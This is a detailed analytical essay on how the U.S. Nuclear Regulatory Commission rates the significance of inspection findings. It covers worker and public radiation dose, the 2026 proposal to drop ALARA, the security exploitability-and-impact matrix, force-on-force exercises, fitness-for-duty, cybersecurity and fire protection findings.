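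In one of the NRC's examples, a worker in a spent fuel transfer canal picked up a piece of radioactive debris against instructions. The dose stayed within the limit, but the manual's rule is "No credit is given for luck." More radioactive pieces lay in the same area, and nothing stopped the worker from picking up one of those.

Inspectors now apply that rule only when they decide whether a deficiency is minor. The 2003 method rated a substantial potential for overexposure White, unless it involved whole-body exposure in a very high radiation area (Yellow) or the only danger was a skin dose from a particle (Green). The August 2026 revision made all of these Green. The NRC lists the change in its revision history without giving a reason.

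The change matters most where dose rates are highest. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Occupational Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2005) notes that a worker in an area with 500 rads an hour can receive 25 rem in three minutes. (For gamma radiation, a rad is about equal to a rem.) A worker who left after 30 seconds would receive about 4.2 rem, and the finding would be Green. After 40 seconds, the dose would be about 5.6 rem and the finding would be Yellow, which is enough to put the plant in Column 3 of the Action Matrix. Under the 2003 method, both findings would have been Yellow. The NRC still assigns a more severe colour for a very high dose rate, but only if the worker has exceeded the limit.

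In 2005 the NRC said that its enforcement process, which can include fines, would not apply to such an event unless an overexposure had occurred. For near misses, it relied on the finding's colour to determine any further action. If the NRC still follows this approach, a near miss in a very high radiation area may now bring neither a fine nor extra inspection. A draft of the NRC's *Occupational Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2002) cautioned that a Green rating does not mean the performance was "good or even acceptable", only that it did not warrant further NRC intervention.

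### When the licensee cannot measure the dose

A method based on dose depends on the licensee measuring it. Badly calibrated instruments, faulty electronic dosimeters (which workers wear to record their exposure) or misread laboratory tests may make this impossible. The NRC calls this a "compromised ability to assess dose" if the licensee failed to account for exposures that exceeded, or could have exceeded, 100 mrem from external radiation or 2% of the annual limit on intake of radioactive material.

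The current definition is broader than the one from 2003. It no longer requires a "chronic" failure, and it also covers misuse of the models that convert measurements into doses. But a finding that was White in 2003 is now Green unless there was also an overexposure.

This makes the rating least reliable at the plants with the worst monitoring. If the dosimeters did not work, inspectors may be unable to show that anyone exceeded the limit, and a finding without an overexposure is Green. Specialists can sometimes reconstruct a dose from surveys and records of where people worked, but the licensee may have to supply much of that evidence. The old White rating avoided this problem because it applied to the loss of measurement itself, whether or not anyone was shown to be overexposed.

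### Collective dose and ALARA

Dose limits protect individuals, but a licensee can keep everyone under the limit and still expose many people unnecessarily. To address this, 10 CFR 20.1101(b) also requires licensees to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The NRC judges compliance by whether the licensee has measures to track exposures and reduce them where necessary, and does not require the lowest dose physically possible. It has acknowledged that this criterion is subjective.

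The NRC rated ALARA findings by collective dose, the sum of the doses to everyone on a job, measured in person-rem. An overrun was normally minor unless the job's collective dose was at least 5 person-rem and exceeded the planned dose by more than 50%. Under the 2003 method, inspectors then checked the plant's three-year average collective dose. The finding was Green if that average was below 135 person-rem per reactor at a pressurised-water plant or 240 at a boiling-water plant. Above those levels, it was White if the job's dose was more than 25 person-rem or there had been more than four lesser overruns. The NRC reasoned that five jobs of 5 person-rem added as much collective dose as one job of 25.

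The 135 and 240 figures were industry medians when the process began, so about half of plants could not receive a White ALARA finding at first, no matter how badly they planned a job. The NRC wanted to direct its inspectors to the plants with the largest radiation challenges. The stricter 2002 draft would have rated any failure on a job of more than 25 person-rem at least White, and Yellow at plants whose averages exceeded 340 or 600 person-rem, depending on the reactor type.

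The August 2026 revision removed this branch. Suppose a pressurised-water plant with a high average plans a repair at 20 person-rem, but poor preparation raises the total to 32, shared equally among 200 workers. The finding would have been White under the old method, because the overrun is 60% and the total exceeds 25 person-rem. Under the current method, the deficiency is minor unless a barrier also failed, because each worker received only 60 mrem more than planned.

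If one worker had received all of the same extra 12 person-rem, that worker would have exceeded twice the annual limit and the finding would be Yellow. Under the linear no-threshold model, the expected number of cancers is the same in both cases. It is reasonable to treat the concentrated dose as worse, because one person bears the whole risk and the licensee has broken a legal limit, but the new method gives no weight to the same expected harm when it is spread across enough workers.

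### Protecting the public

The NRC's *Public Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2026) took effect on 7 August 2026. For findings about effluents (the liquids and gases a plant releases) or radioactive material that leaves the plant's control, the finding's colour depends on the dose to a member of the public. Its dose thresholds are higher than those in the 2021 technical basis.

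| Dose to a member of the public | 2021 basis | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 25 mrem, up to 100 mrem | White | Green |
| Above 100 mrem, up to 500 mrem | Yellow | White |
| Above 500 mrem, up to 1,000 mrem | Red | Yellow |
| Above 1,000 mrem | Red | Red |

The White threshold for stray radioactive material used to be 5 mrem, a figure based on the ALARA guidelines for effluents. The panels set low thresholds partly to maintain public confidence, because people care about a plant's control of radioactive material even when the amounts are tiny. In 2021 the NRC still considered the original thresholds appropriate.

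Inspectors now use the best estimate of the dose an actual person received. Suppose a badly calibrated monitor lets a plant release too much contaminated water. The licensee calculates that a hypothetical person drinking from the river would have received 150 mrem, above the legal limit. Nobody drank there, and the most exposed actual person, an angler, received about 40 mrem, so the finding is Green. Under the 2021 thresholds, it would have been White at 40 mrem and Yellow at 150.

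The rating of effluent programme failures has also changed. A pressurised-water plant lost control of a large amount of radioactive liquid, and the NRC concluded that the dose was below 1 mrem and therefore insignificant. But the licensee had not assessed the possible effect on the public or adequately controlled the release, and the agency decided that the site warranted a supplemental inspection, the response that a White finding brings. Staff used this case to justify a White rating for any "substantial failure" of an effluent programme, whatever the dose. The current text has no such rule, so a comparable failure could still be more than minor, but with a dose that small it would be rated no higher than Green.

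The NRC always rates environmental monitoring findings, such as a failure to test water or soil near the plant, as Green. It reasons that monitoring only verifies that other controls work. If sampling detects an unexpected release, inspectors rate the failure that caused it as an effluent finding.

For transport and for the security of radioactive sources, the NRC often rates a failure that has harmed nobody. The main thresholds are these:

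| Failure | Green | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment in the wrong package | Contents did not need a Type B package | Contents needed Type B | Contents above 5 times the Type A limit | Above 10 times |
| Radiation outside a package exceeds the limit | Up to 2 times, out of public reach | Within public reach, or 2 to 5 times out of reach | 5 to 10 times | Above 10 times |
| Removable contamination on a package exceeds the limit | Up to 5 times | Above 5 times | Above 50 times | Above 100 times, with a public area contaminated |
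| Breach of a package below Type B | No contents lost | Contents lost; public dose up to 500 mrem | Public dose above 500 mrem, up to 1 rem | Public dose above 1 rem |
| Breach of a Type B package | – | – | No contents lost | Contents lost |
| Contents outside the package's certificate | Minor discrepancy | One critical parameter, such as temperature | More than one | – |
| Theft of a source | – | – | Category 2 | Category 1 (more dangerous) |

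Type A packages carry limited quantities of radioactive material, and Type B packages carry larger ones and must withstand severe accidents. If a lesser package is breached, a worker dose above 5 rem makes the finding Yellow, and one above 25 rem makes it Red. Loss of contents from the simplest packages is Green if nobody receives a dose.

For stored sources, inspectors check whether several protections failed at once. The finding is White if a barrier around the source failed and the licensee also could not detect an intruder, or if a lesser weakness in the secure area coincided with a weakness in the checks that would reveal a missing source. One weakness alone is rated Green. Allowing an untrustworthy person unescorted access is White, but the licensee can reduce it to Green if a prompt background check shows that the person was trustworthy after all.

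### Is "substantial potential" a probability?

The technician who left after four minutes avoided an overexposure by one minute. Let *T* be the time a worker might have spent in the room, *r* the dose rate and *L* the limit. Then

P(overexposure) = P(*T* > *L*/*r*)

With *L* at 5 rem and *r* at 1 rem a minute, this is the chance of staying longer than five minutes. If every length of stay between two and eight minutes was equally likely, the chance was (8 − 5)/(8 − 2), or one half. If an inspector rated only the actual dose, the same failure to survey the room would be Green half the time and White the other half. The colour would then depend partly on luck, which the "substantial potential" test was meant to prevent.

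The test involves a rough judgment about probability, because inspectors exclude freak events when they decide that a change in circumstances was "minor" and a scenario "reasonable". But the NRC sets no minimum probability. If half of the debris in the canal was dangerous, the worker had perhaps an even chance of picking up a dangerous piece. If one piece in a hundred was dangerous, the chance was perhaps 1%. An inspector could find a substantial potential in either case. Inspectors also do not estimate how often workers enter the canal, so the test cannot give a frequency comparable to ΔCDF.

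The NRC also states that its concern is whether the licensee met its responsibility to provide adequate controls, not how large the potential dose was. Suppose two technicians each leave after four minutes, one because a dosimeter alarm sounded and the other because of a phone call. The alarm is a control that should work next time, but the phone call protected the second technician only by chance, even if people happen to phone that room every few minutes. "Substantial potential" is therefore best understood as two judgments, that an overexposure was reasonably likely and that no adequate control was in place to prevent it.

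One argument for no longer rating potential overexposures White is that inspectors can almost always imagine a worse outcome, and two inspectors may disagree about which outcomes are reasonable to consider. They have less to argue about when the dose has been measured. But an equipment finding can be White even when no accident has happened, because the risk model estimates how much the problem raised the chance of one. By counting only actual overexposures, the NRC has avoided a difficult judgment but ignored much of the danger.

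The transport rules offer a middle course. If a licensee ships seven times the Type A limit in a Type A package, the finding is Yellow even if the package arrives safely. Inspectors don't need to imagine an accident, because the limit was set by assuming one. For external radiation, it is based on the amount of material that would give someone standing one metre away 5 rem in half an hour. A similar rule for workers could rate uncontrolled entry to a room by the dose rate inside. Inspectors can measure that rate, and it doesn't depend on the timing of the phone call.

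The NRC does not follow this approach in all of its transport rules. If the emergency telephone number on a shipment is missing, the finding is Green as long as nobody needed the number. A failure to respond on time in a real emergency is a White finding.

### The proposal to remove ALARA

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. On 1 July 2026, the agency proposed removing ALARA from its regulations, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). The proposed rule would introduce a "graded approach to dose management", under which licensees must add protective measures as actual or expected doses pass set thresholds. These measures are meant to provide reasonable assurance that doses stay within the limit, according to the definition quoted by Holland & Knight (2026). Licensees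 would no longer have a general duty to reduce doses further.

The NRC argues that ALARA has no clear stopping point, that licensees spend widely different amounts on reducing dose, and that the rule invites inconsistent enforcement. In 2021 it rejected petitions to remove ALARA, explaining that the duty required only reasonable efforts. It now says this description is still correct but the duty has proved difficult to put into practice. According to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the change removes ambiguity and leaves exposure standards alone.

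The scientific dispute concerns low doses. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, quoted in the proposal, describes the evidence for the linear model as "considerable, although not decisive". Studies find cancer risk proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, any increase is very hard to detect because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. This uncertainty does not show that low doses are safe. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now.

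Licensees could also argue that further protection would cost too much. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost for doses below 5 rem a year. At that rate, preventing the overrun in the repair that ran 12 person-rem over plan would be worth up to $62,400. A dollar figure is clearer than "reasonably achievable", but it gives each person-rem the same value no matter how many people share the dose. That makes sense if harm is proportional to dose, the assumption the NRC is reconsidering.

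The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 15 July, with comments due by 31 August (National Law Review, 2026). It was still a proposal on 27 August (Brumfiel, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026). The NRC must answer the comments and then send the rule for a second White House review (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). The executive order's deadline for final rules was 23 November (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026), but no final version of this rule has been found.

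The NRC changed its rating methods before the final rule was issued. It removed ALARA from the worker method on 3 August, four weeks before the comment period closed and while the legal duty was still in force. An inspector could therefore find a breach of ALARA that could not be given a colour unless it also met one of the other tests. The old method had fixed thresholds of 5 and 25 person-rem, so the subjectivity that the agency objects to lay mainly in the planned dose, which licensees estimated themselves. A high estimate made an overrun less likely, and the NRC also warned inspectors about licensees that split work into small jobs to avoid findings.

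If the duty were removed, the NRC could still rate poor dose planning. Licensees may keep their ALARA programmes, and inspectors could still treat a breach of one as a performance deficiency. The graded approach would also create requirements for expected doses, so a licensee could breach them before anyone was overexposed. But the NRC would have to decide how serious such breaches are, because under the current worker method they can be Green at most.

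Changes to the limits would directly affect the colours. The proposal would keep the standard limits but allow more exceptions, including planned worker doses above some annual limits and case-by-case variances for the public. The NRC already measures public dose against any higher limit it has approved for a plant. If a neighbour receives 600 mrem from an effluent release, the finding is Yellow at a plant with the ordinary 100 mrem limit but White at a plant approved for 500 mrem.

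## Security findings: exploitability and impact

An attacker could cause core damage on purpose, so in principle the NRC could rate a gap in a plant's security by its ΔCDF, as it rates a broken pump. It has no process for doing so. *Recommended Revisions to the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2025), in which NRC staff asked the Commissioners to approve a new method, explains that the staff have no realistic figures for how often attacks would happen or how often security officers would fail. The staff consider it inaccurate and overly conservative to assume an attack probability of 1.0 instead.

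If a security finding were rated by the change in core damage frequency (ΔCDF), its colour would depend on an attack rate that nobody can defend. Suppose a deficiency adds 0.001 to the chance that an attack would damage the core. If analysts assume one attack a year, ΔCDF is 10⁻³ and the finding is Red, but if they assume one in ten thousand years, ΔCDF is 10⁻⁷ and the finding is Green.

In emergency planning, the NRC sets the probability of an accident to 1.0, but inspectors never use that figure to calculate a yearly frequency and compare it with a fixed threshold. The security method that took effect on 9 July 2026 doesn't use yearly frequencies either. Inspectors assume that an attacker exists, then judge how likely that attacker would be to discover and use the deficiency, and how badly it would weaken the plant's defences.

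The assumed attacker is the "design basis threat", an adversary defined by regulation that a plant must be able to defend itself against. The definition covers both insiders and outsiders. The NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) says that the agency revised the capabilities it attributes to this adversary after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC does not make the details public. Because the attacker is fixed, inspectors at every plant apply the same standard and do not have to speculate about who might attack.

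Leaving out the frequency of attacks is less safe than leaving out the frequency of accidents, because an attacker may choose a plant whose weaknesses are easy to see. A pipe, by contrast, does not break more often because the county has a poor evacuation plan. The exploitability rating accounts for some of this difference, since inspectors give a higher level to weaknesses that outsiders could notice.

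The method refers to three kinds of area at a plant. The owner-controlled area is the land around the plant, the protected area lies inside a guarded perimeter, and vital areas hold the most important equipment. The NRC assumes that the attacker wants to disable a complete "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause significant core damage or uncover spent fuel.

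The NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) has inspectors rate mislaid security information with a decision tree, unguarded openings by counting the remaining barriers, and most other problems with a matrix.

### Mislaid security information

"Safeguards Information" is unclassified but sensitive information about how a plant is protected, such as its security plan. The NRC used to rely on qualitative considerations and management discretion to rate lapses in protecting this information. The results were neither consistent nor repeatable, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026), so the agency wrote a decision tree.

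The inspector first checks whether the information would give an attacker a real advantage, as security plans, staffing numbers for armed responders, or generic documents that could affect several plants would. If not, the lapse is minor. For paper documents and unencrypted storage devices, the colour then depends on where the material was, whether a casual observer could have spotted it, and for how long.

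| Where the material was | In plain view | Out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Protected area | Green, however long | Green, however long |
| Locked part of the owner-controlled area, with known users and entry records | White after 14 days | White after 30 days |
| Elsewhere in the owner-controlled area | White after 1 hour | White after 96 hours |
| Off site, in a locked place with known users and entry records | White after 1 hour | White after 96 hours |
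| Off site, anywhere else | White at once | White at once |

A security plan left for two hours on a desk in an unlocked office building on the plant's land is therefore White. The finding would be Green if the plan had been in a drawer of that desk, even for three days. Unmarked storage devices always count as in plain view, because somebody might pick one up and use it without knowing what it held. The tree also has branches for encrypted devices, shipments, and files on networks. A network lapse is Green if the licensee discovers it within seven days and starts cleaning up within 24 hours of discovery.

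The NRC caps findings inside the protected area at Green because everyone allowed there without an escort has already passed the background checks required to see the information involved. The only requirement they might not meet is a need to know it.

The time limits look like a rough model of likelihood, but they do not follow a single formula. Hiding a document makes the limit 96 times as long in an unlocked area but only about twice as long in a locked one. The technical basis explains why time and visibility matter but does not derive the limits.

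Inspectors ignore whether anyone read the document, so luck does not affect the colour a licensee gets. The NRC reasons that the licensee does not necessarily control whether anyone reads it, and handles actual disclosures through its enforcement policy instead. The following month, the agency did the opposite in its radiation method for workers.

Inspectors use a similar flowchart for missing nuclear material. If the licensee finds the material in an approved storage place within seven days, the finding is Green. It is White if the search takes longer or the material turns up elsewhere, and Yellow if further searching is unlikely to succeed. A finding that involves less than a gram of material other than fuel is always Green. The technical basis conflicts with the flowchart because it treats material found in the wrong place as "lost", and the flowchart rates lost material Yellow.

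### Counting the barriers that remain

An unattended opening is a gap, through or beneath a security boundary, that nobody watches continuously. If a licensee has failed to protect an opening that an attacker could exploit, inspectors count the physical barriers and intrusion detection systems that remain between the opening and a complete target set.

| Barriers or detection systems remaining | Opening from outside into the protected area | Opening from outside into a vital area |
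|---|---|---|
| Two or more | Green | White |
| One | White | White |
| None | Yellow | Yellow |

An opening from the protected area into a vital area is always rated Green, because an attacker would first have to get past the perimeter's detection systems and staff screening. An opening into a vital area is also Green if it leads to only part of a target set and there is at least one barrier in the way. The procedure assigns no colour to a vital-area opening that leads to part of a target set with no barrier in the way.

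This quantifies defence in depth, since each barrier an attacker must break through gives the security force another chance to notice and respond. A barrier counts only if it appears in the licensee's security plan or procedures and security staff monitor or periodically check it. Two devices in the same place, such as a door and the alarm attached to it, count as one because an attacker might deal with both together.

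Counting barriers is reasonable if they are roughly comparable in strength and do not fail for the same reason. If an attacker has a chance *q* of passing any one barrier unnoticed, and the barriers work independently, the chance of passing *n* of them is *q*ⁿ. With *q* at one in ten, an attacker would succeed once in 100 attempts against two barriers, once in ten against one, and every time against none. Each missing barrier would make success ten times as likely, the same ratio as between neighbouring ΔCDF thresholds. The NRC claims no such figure, and real barriers differ in strength.

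Openings created by unplanned work are rated Green if they last less than seven days. An attacker would struggle to plan around a gap that appears without warning and soon closes.

### The exploitability and impact matrix

The NRC rates most other physical security findings with a matrix it introduced in July 2026. Under its earlier *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2022), inspectors used a screen for selected events and a worksheet to count the parts of the security programme that a deficiency affected. Staff concluded that the worksheet could overstate a problem's significance and produce inconsistent colour ratings. They replaced it partly because of two disputed findings from 2022.

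Inspectors now rate each deficiency on two scales. "Likelihood of exploitability" is how likely the design basis threat would be to identify or use the deficiency. It has three levels, with these criteria:

| Criterion | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error: who was involved | Only "critical group" staff, in the most sensitive jobs (contraband excluded) | Other staff and contractors cleared for unescorted access | Visitors and others without that clearance |
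| Programme failure: how long it lasted | Under 30 days | 30 days to one year | Over one year |
| How an attacker could learn of it | Not readily observable, predictable or repeatable | From access to the site or to unprotected procedures | From public information or observation |
| Perimeter detection affected | Limited or isolated | Several consecutive sections | Over 75% of sections, or a component whose failure alone is decisive |

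The other scale is the deficiency's impact on the physical protection programme, meaning how far it reduces the licensee's ability to defend against the design basis threat. The effect is limited at the low level, moderate at the medium level and significant at the high level. The NRC illustrates each level with examples, including these:

| Problem | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed responders or alarm operators unable to respond | One | Several | A full shift |
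| Newly discovered weakness in the defensive strategy | Exposes part of a target set | Exposes a complete set, but the defenders can respond | Exposes a complete set, and the defenders cannot prevent its loss |
| Control of entry | Poor search, but no contraband present | Someone whom screening should have excluded entered the protected area | Contraband entered, or an intruder entered undetected and uncontrolled |

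A deficiency that does not reach the low level is minor. For the rest, the two ratings give the colour:

| Impact | Exploitability I | Exploitability II | Exploitability III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Green | Green | Green |
| Medium | Green | Green | White |
| High | Green | White | Yellow |

Six of the nine combinations are Green, and none is Red.

When a deficiency meets several exploitability criteria, inspectors average the levels and round to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up. They count only the highest level that applies within each criterion. For impact, they use the highest level that applies overall because, the NRC explains, the levels form a continuous progression and a high rating already includes the medium one.

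In one of the manual's examples, a full shift of security officers worked for 60 days without all of their required training and so lacked important skills. The finding is White because the impact is high and duration, the only exploitability criterion applied, is at Level II. It would have been Green at 29 days and Yellow after more than a year. The matrix therefore combines severity with duration, as analysts do for the pump, but its time scale has only three steps.

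The Green rating at 29 days is uncomfortable, because the plant had a shift that could not carry out its defensive strategy. The rating follows from the matrix's left-hand column, where even the most serious weakness is Green if an attacker would have been unlikely to discover it. Such a rating depends heavily on whether the inspectors are right about what an attacker could learn.

### Human error and programme failure

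Suppose a trained officer with a sound procedure forgets to search one bag. The NRC calls this a human performance deficiency, meaning an unpredictable, non-repetitive event that would not have happened if staff had followed their procedures and training. An attacker cannot plan to exploit it. If the procedure itself omits the search, the deficiency is "programmatic". The gap is there every day, and an insider could find it by reading the procedure, or an outsider could find it by watching officers follow it.

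Inspectors therefore rate a programme failure by how long it lasted, since an attacker has more chance to discover a gap that persists. They rate a human error by which people, vehicles or packages were involved. An error that lets a visitor through unsearched is more exploitable than the same error with an employee, because the licensee has already vetted the employee.

Industry representatives had asked for this distinction, which can change a finding's colour. For example, if several armed responders were out of position, the impact would be medium. If inspectors treated the lapse as a single error affecting only critical-group staff, it would be Level I and the finding would be Green. If managers had tolerated the practice for over a year, it would be a programme failure at Level III and the finding would be White. The NRC says that weak leadership, culture or accountability can turn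 individual mistakes into a programme failure once they become repetitive or predictable. It does not say how many mistakes that takes, so a licensee has reason to argue that each lapse was a separate human error.

If inspectors cannot establish how long a programme failure lasted, they assume it lasted more than a year. The emergency preparedness method is more lenient because it counts the duration from the time of discovery.

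### Backup power and a missed firearm

In the manual's backup-power example, a licensee failed to correct a fault in the power supply for its security systems. If the plant had lost outside power, the detection system around the protected area could have failed with nothing to compensate. The fault had existed for over a year and appeared in maintenance records.

The inspector applies three exploitability criteria. The fault affected more than 75% of the perimeter, or a component whose failure alone would be decisive (Level III). It was a programme failure lasting over a year (Level III). People with access to the site or its procedures could have identified it (Level II). The average is

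(3 + 3 + 2) / 3 = 2.67

which rounds to Level III. The impact is medium, because an unauthorised person could have entered the protected area undetected. The finding is White. Had the fault lasted less than a year, the levels would have been III, II and II, with an average of 2.33, and the finding would have been Green.

The finding gets the same colour whether or not the plant ever lost outside power. NRC staff thought the old method put too much weight on whether an event had occurred. A trial on 35 past findings included two power failures that differed mainly in whether an event had occurred.

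In the manual's contraband example, a security officer failed to notice a firearm in a contractor's vehicle before it entered the protected area. An employee escorted the contractor and controlled the vehicle throughout, but did not know about the firearm and so could not vouch for control of it. For exploitability, the officer's error rates Level III because it involved a person without unescorted access, and Level I because it was not readily observable, predictable or repeatable. The average is Level II. The impact is high because contraband entered the protected area. Together, these ratings make the finding White. If inspectors took the highest exploitability level, as they do for impact, the finding would be Yellow.

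Luck still affects some ratings. If the vehicle in the firearm case had contained no firearm, the same poor search would have matched the manual's example of a poor search with no contraband, so the impact would have been low and the finding Green. The licensee controls only the quality of the search, which is the same in both cases.

### Does averaging make sense?

Levels I, II and III rank deficiencies by exploitability, but they don't show how much more exploitable one is than another. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, called such scales ordinal and argued that, strictly speaking, people should not average them, because an average treats the steps between ranks as equal. Stevens accepted that averaging them often gives useful results.

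This objection affects few results under the NRC's rule. A deficiency normally meets at most three criteria, since human error and programme failure are alternatives. If Level II were somewhere other than midway between Levels I and III, and inspectors still rounded to the nearest level, only two combinations could give a different result: I, I, III and I, III, III. Suppose the levels stood for a 1%, 10% and 90% chance that the attacker would find and use the weakness. The average for I, III, III would be about 60%, which is closest to Level III, whereas the NRC's arithmetic gives 2.33 and so Level II. With a high impact, the finding would then be Yellow instead of White. Changing the spacing would not affect the results for the backup power and the firearm.

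Whether a low level on one criterion should cancel a high level on another depends on how the criteria are related. If an attacker must both learn of a weakness and be in a position to use it, the chance of success cannot exceed the chance of the less likely condition, so the lowest level should apply. If either condition would be enough, the highest level should apply. The NRC's documents are inconsistent about whether both are needed. The staff's paper describes an attacker who can "identify and exploit" a deficiency, but the procedure uses the phrase "identify or utilize".

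| Rule for combining levels | Backup power (III, III, II; medium impact) | Firearm (III, I; high impact) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | Green | Green |
| Average (the NRC's rule) | White | White |
| Highest level | White | Yellow |

The firearm finding could thus be rated any of three colours on the same facts. The NRC defends averaging in its technical basis, saying it "adds additional realism" because factors that make a deficiency harder to exploit can offset those that make it easier. This is a fair reason not to always take the highest level, which would ignore everything in the licensee's favour, but it does not show that averaging lowers the rating by the right amount. The NRC offers no evidence on that point, and with no data on attacks it would have trouble finding any.

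Because halves round up, averaging two levels gives a lower result than taking the highest only when the levels are I and III. With three criteria it does so more often, and a fact that does nothing to excuse the licensee can lower the finding's colour. For example, a programme failure that has lasted over a year (III) and affects several consecutive sections of the perimeter (II) averages 2.5, which rounds to III. With a medium impact, the finding is White. If the inspector then notes that anyone with access to the site could have spotted the failure (II), the average falls to 2.33, which rounds to II, and the finding becomes Green.

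Inspectors could avoid this by applying the same criteria every time. Every deficiency is visible to some degree, so they could always rate how an attacker might learn of it. But the manual's examples of untrained officers and of a cyber weakness in a security system use only duration. The cyber example also describes a weakness that lasted between 30 days and a year, but rates it Level II as a failure of "over one year". The criteria put anything over a year at Level III, which with the example's high impact would make the finding Yellow instead of White.

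Risk matrices have limits regardless of how inspectors arrive at the two ratings. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, treated risk as probability multiplied by consequence and worked out the conditions a matrix must meet to be consistent with that formula. For instance, a cell with the worst rating should not touch one with the best, and the worst rating should not appear in the lowest row or column. The NRC's matrix meets both conditions.

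Cox also showed that matrices lump very different risks together and can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. That can happen here. Suppose Level II covers chances from 10% to 50% and Level III anything higher, while medium impact runs from 10 to 50 on some scale of harm. A deficiency with a 49% chance and a harm of 49 has an expected harm of about 24 and is rated Green. One with a 51% chance and a harm of 11 is rated White, although its expected harm is only about 5.6. Any method with cut-offs, including ΔCDF, treats cases on either side of a line differently. But analysts using ΔCDF multiply before applying the cut-off, so the larger estimated risk never gets the lower colour.

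### The Commission's decision

The Commissioners never ruled on the new security method, which the staff sent them for approval in October 2025. In January 2026 they decided that the staff need only inform them of changes to the oversight process that had previously needed their approval. The staff then asked to withdraw the security paper, and the Commission agreed in the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memorandum SECY-25-0087* (2026) of 11 June. The memorandum required no changes to the method, only that the staff send the Commissioners' assistants a note before putting it into use, which they did four weeks later. By contrast, the Commissioners had voted on the main change to the emergency preparedness method.

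The staff had at least presented the matrix at two public meetings in mid-2025 and revised it after participants objected that findings about access authorisation could unintentionally escalate to higher colours. According to the NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), the agency also replaced its first security method, issued in April 2000, with an interim version in February 2001 after finding the original "incompatible with assessing the significance of inspection findings". For rare failures that the matrix cannot handle, inspectors may use the qualitative criteria in Appendix M.

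### Mock attacks

Every three years the NRC tests a plant's guards in a force-on-force exercise, in which a mock adversary team tries to reach a target set. The exercise is "effective" if the guards protect the target set and "ineffective" if the attackers simulate destroying or disabling all of it. It is "indeterminate" if the outcome is impossible to judge, for example because the exercise controllers made a mistake.

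Under the NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, an ineffective exercise is a Green finding. The NRC reviews the licensee's corrective actions and runs another exercise, but the finding does not change the plant's position in the Action Matrix. The NRC rates deficiencies in an effective or indeterminate exercise using the baseline security method, under which they can be White or Yellow. The maximum rating is therefore less severe for an ineffective exercise than for deficiencies in an indeterminate one.

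A Green rating is hard to reconcile with the rest of the security method, because the whole system exists to prevent the loss of a complete target set. If an inspector found on paper a weakness that exposed a complete target set and that the defenders could not counter, the impact would be high and the finding could be Yellow. One defence of the Green rating is that an exercise tests a single scenario on one day, and guards may lose through bad luck. The repeat exercise also brings more scrutiny than a Green finding normally would. If an exercise reveals flaws in the defensive strategy that the force-on-force method does not capture, NRC managers may evaluate them further.

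The NRC is moving further from treating these exercises as tests to pass or fail. In April 2026 the Commissioners decided that descriptions of outcomes should focus on learning and correcting weaknesses, and they gave licensees a larger role in designing scenarios. Industry groups are developing a new scoring method, which NRC staff will evaluate before endorsing. After the current three-year cycle, the agency will observe one exercise that the licensee runs. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) gives 2028 as the end date for NRC-led drills.

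It is slightly unclear which rating method is current. The July 2026 technical basis describes a three-part security appendix and leaves out force-on-force, but a contents list from the NRC (2026) still showed the 2025 method as current on 28 August.

### Fitness for duty and cybersecurity

Fitness-for-duty rules are meant to ensure that workers are reliable and not impaired, for example by drugs. Inspectors rate failures to meet these rules with the exploitability and impact matrix at operating plants, and with a points system at reactors under construction. In the points system, each inspection requirement belongs to one of three tiers, and a failure under a Tier I requirement scores the most. The score rises if the failure involved work on structures, systems or components that matter to safety or security, or allowed an unfit person to do such work. A building site has no reactor core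 to damage, so the points represent the harm that a bad weld or a wrongly installed alarm might do once the plant is running.

Adding points has the same weakness as averaging levels, because the total is meaningful only if the point values reflect real differences in importance. The NRC derived the values from its inspection procedures, not from data on what unfit workers had done, and ranked the requirements by their significance to the programme.

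Inspectors rate a cybersecurity finding Green if no attacker could exploit the deficiency, or if existing controls would detect and contain an attack. They skip this screening if an actual cyberattack harmed a safety, security or emergency function. They rate all other findings by their consequences, using the matrix for damage to security systems, the planning-standard tables for damage to emergency functions during a real emergency, and a separate decision tree for damage to reactor safety. In that tree, a deficiency that could disable one important safety system rates lower than one that could prevent the plant from shutting down safely.

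The requirements behind these findings may also change soon. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed revising the security and fitness-for-duty rules to reduce the burden on licensees.

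## Reactor findings the plant model cannot estimate

The NRC does not calculate ΔCDF for security findings because nobody knows how often attackers would strike. Risk can also be hard to calculate in the cornerstones that do rely on risk models. Estimates of how often a river will rise above a plant's flood barriers can be very uncertain. Calculating the risk from every faulty fire door would take more effort than most of them warrant, so inspectors first ask qualitative questions about fire protection findings and estimate a frequency only if the answers are not enough to rate the finding. They rate findings about the loss of a large area of a plant to explosion or fire by considering which response strategies would fail. For findings that fit no other method, NRC managers weigh a list of attributes.

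### Fire protection

A fire can disable several safety systems at once if their cables run through the same room. Licensees try to prevent fires, quickly detect and put out any that start, and protect enough equipment to shut the reactor down safely if a fire keeps burning. The NRC's *Fire Protection Significance Determination Process* (2026), Appendix F of the manual, took effect on 18 May. Its first phase is mostly qualitative, and its second estimates ΔCDF.

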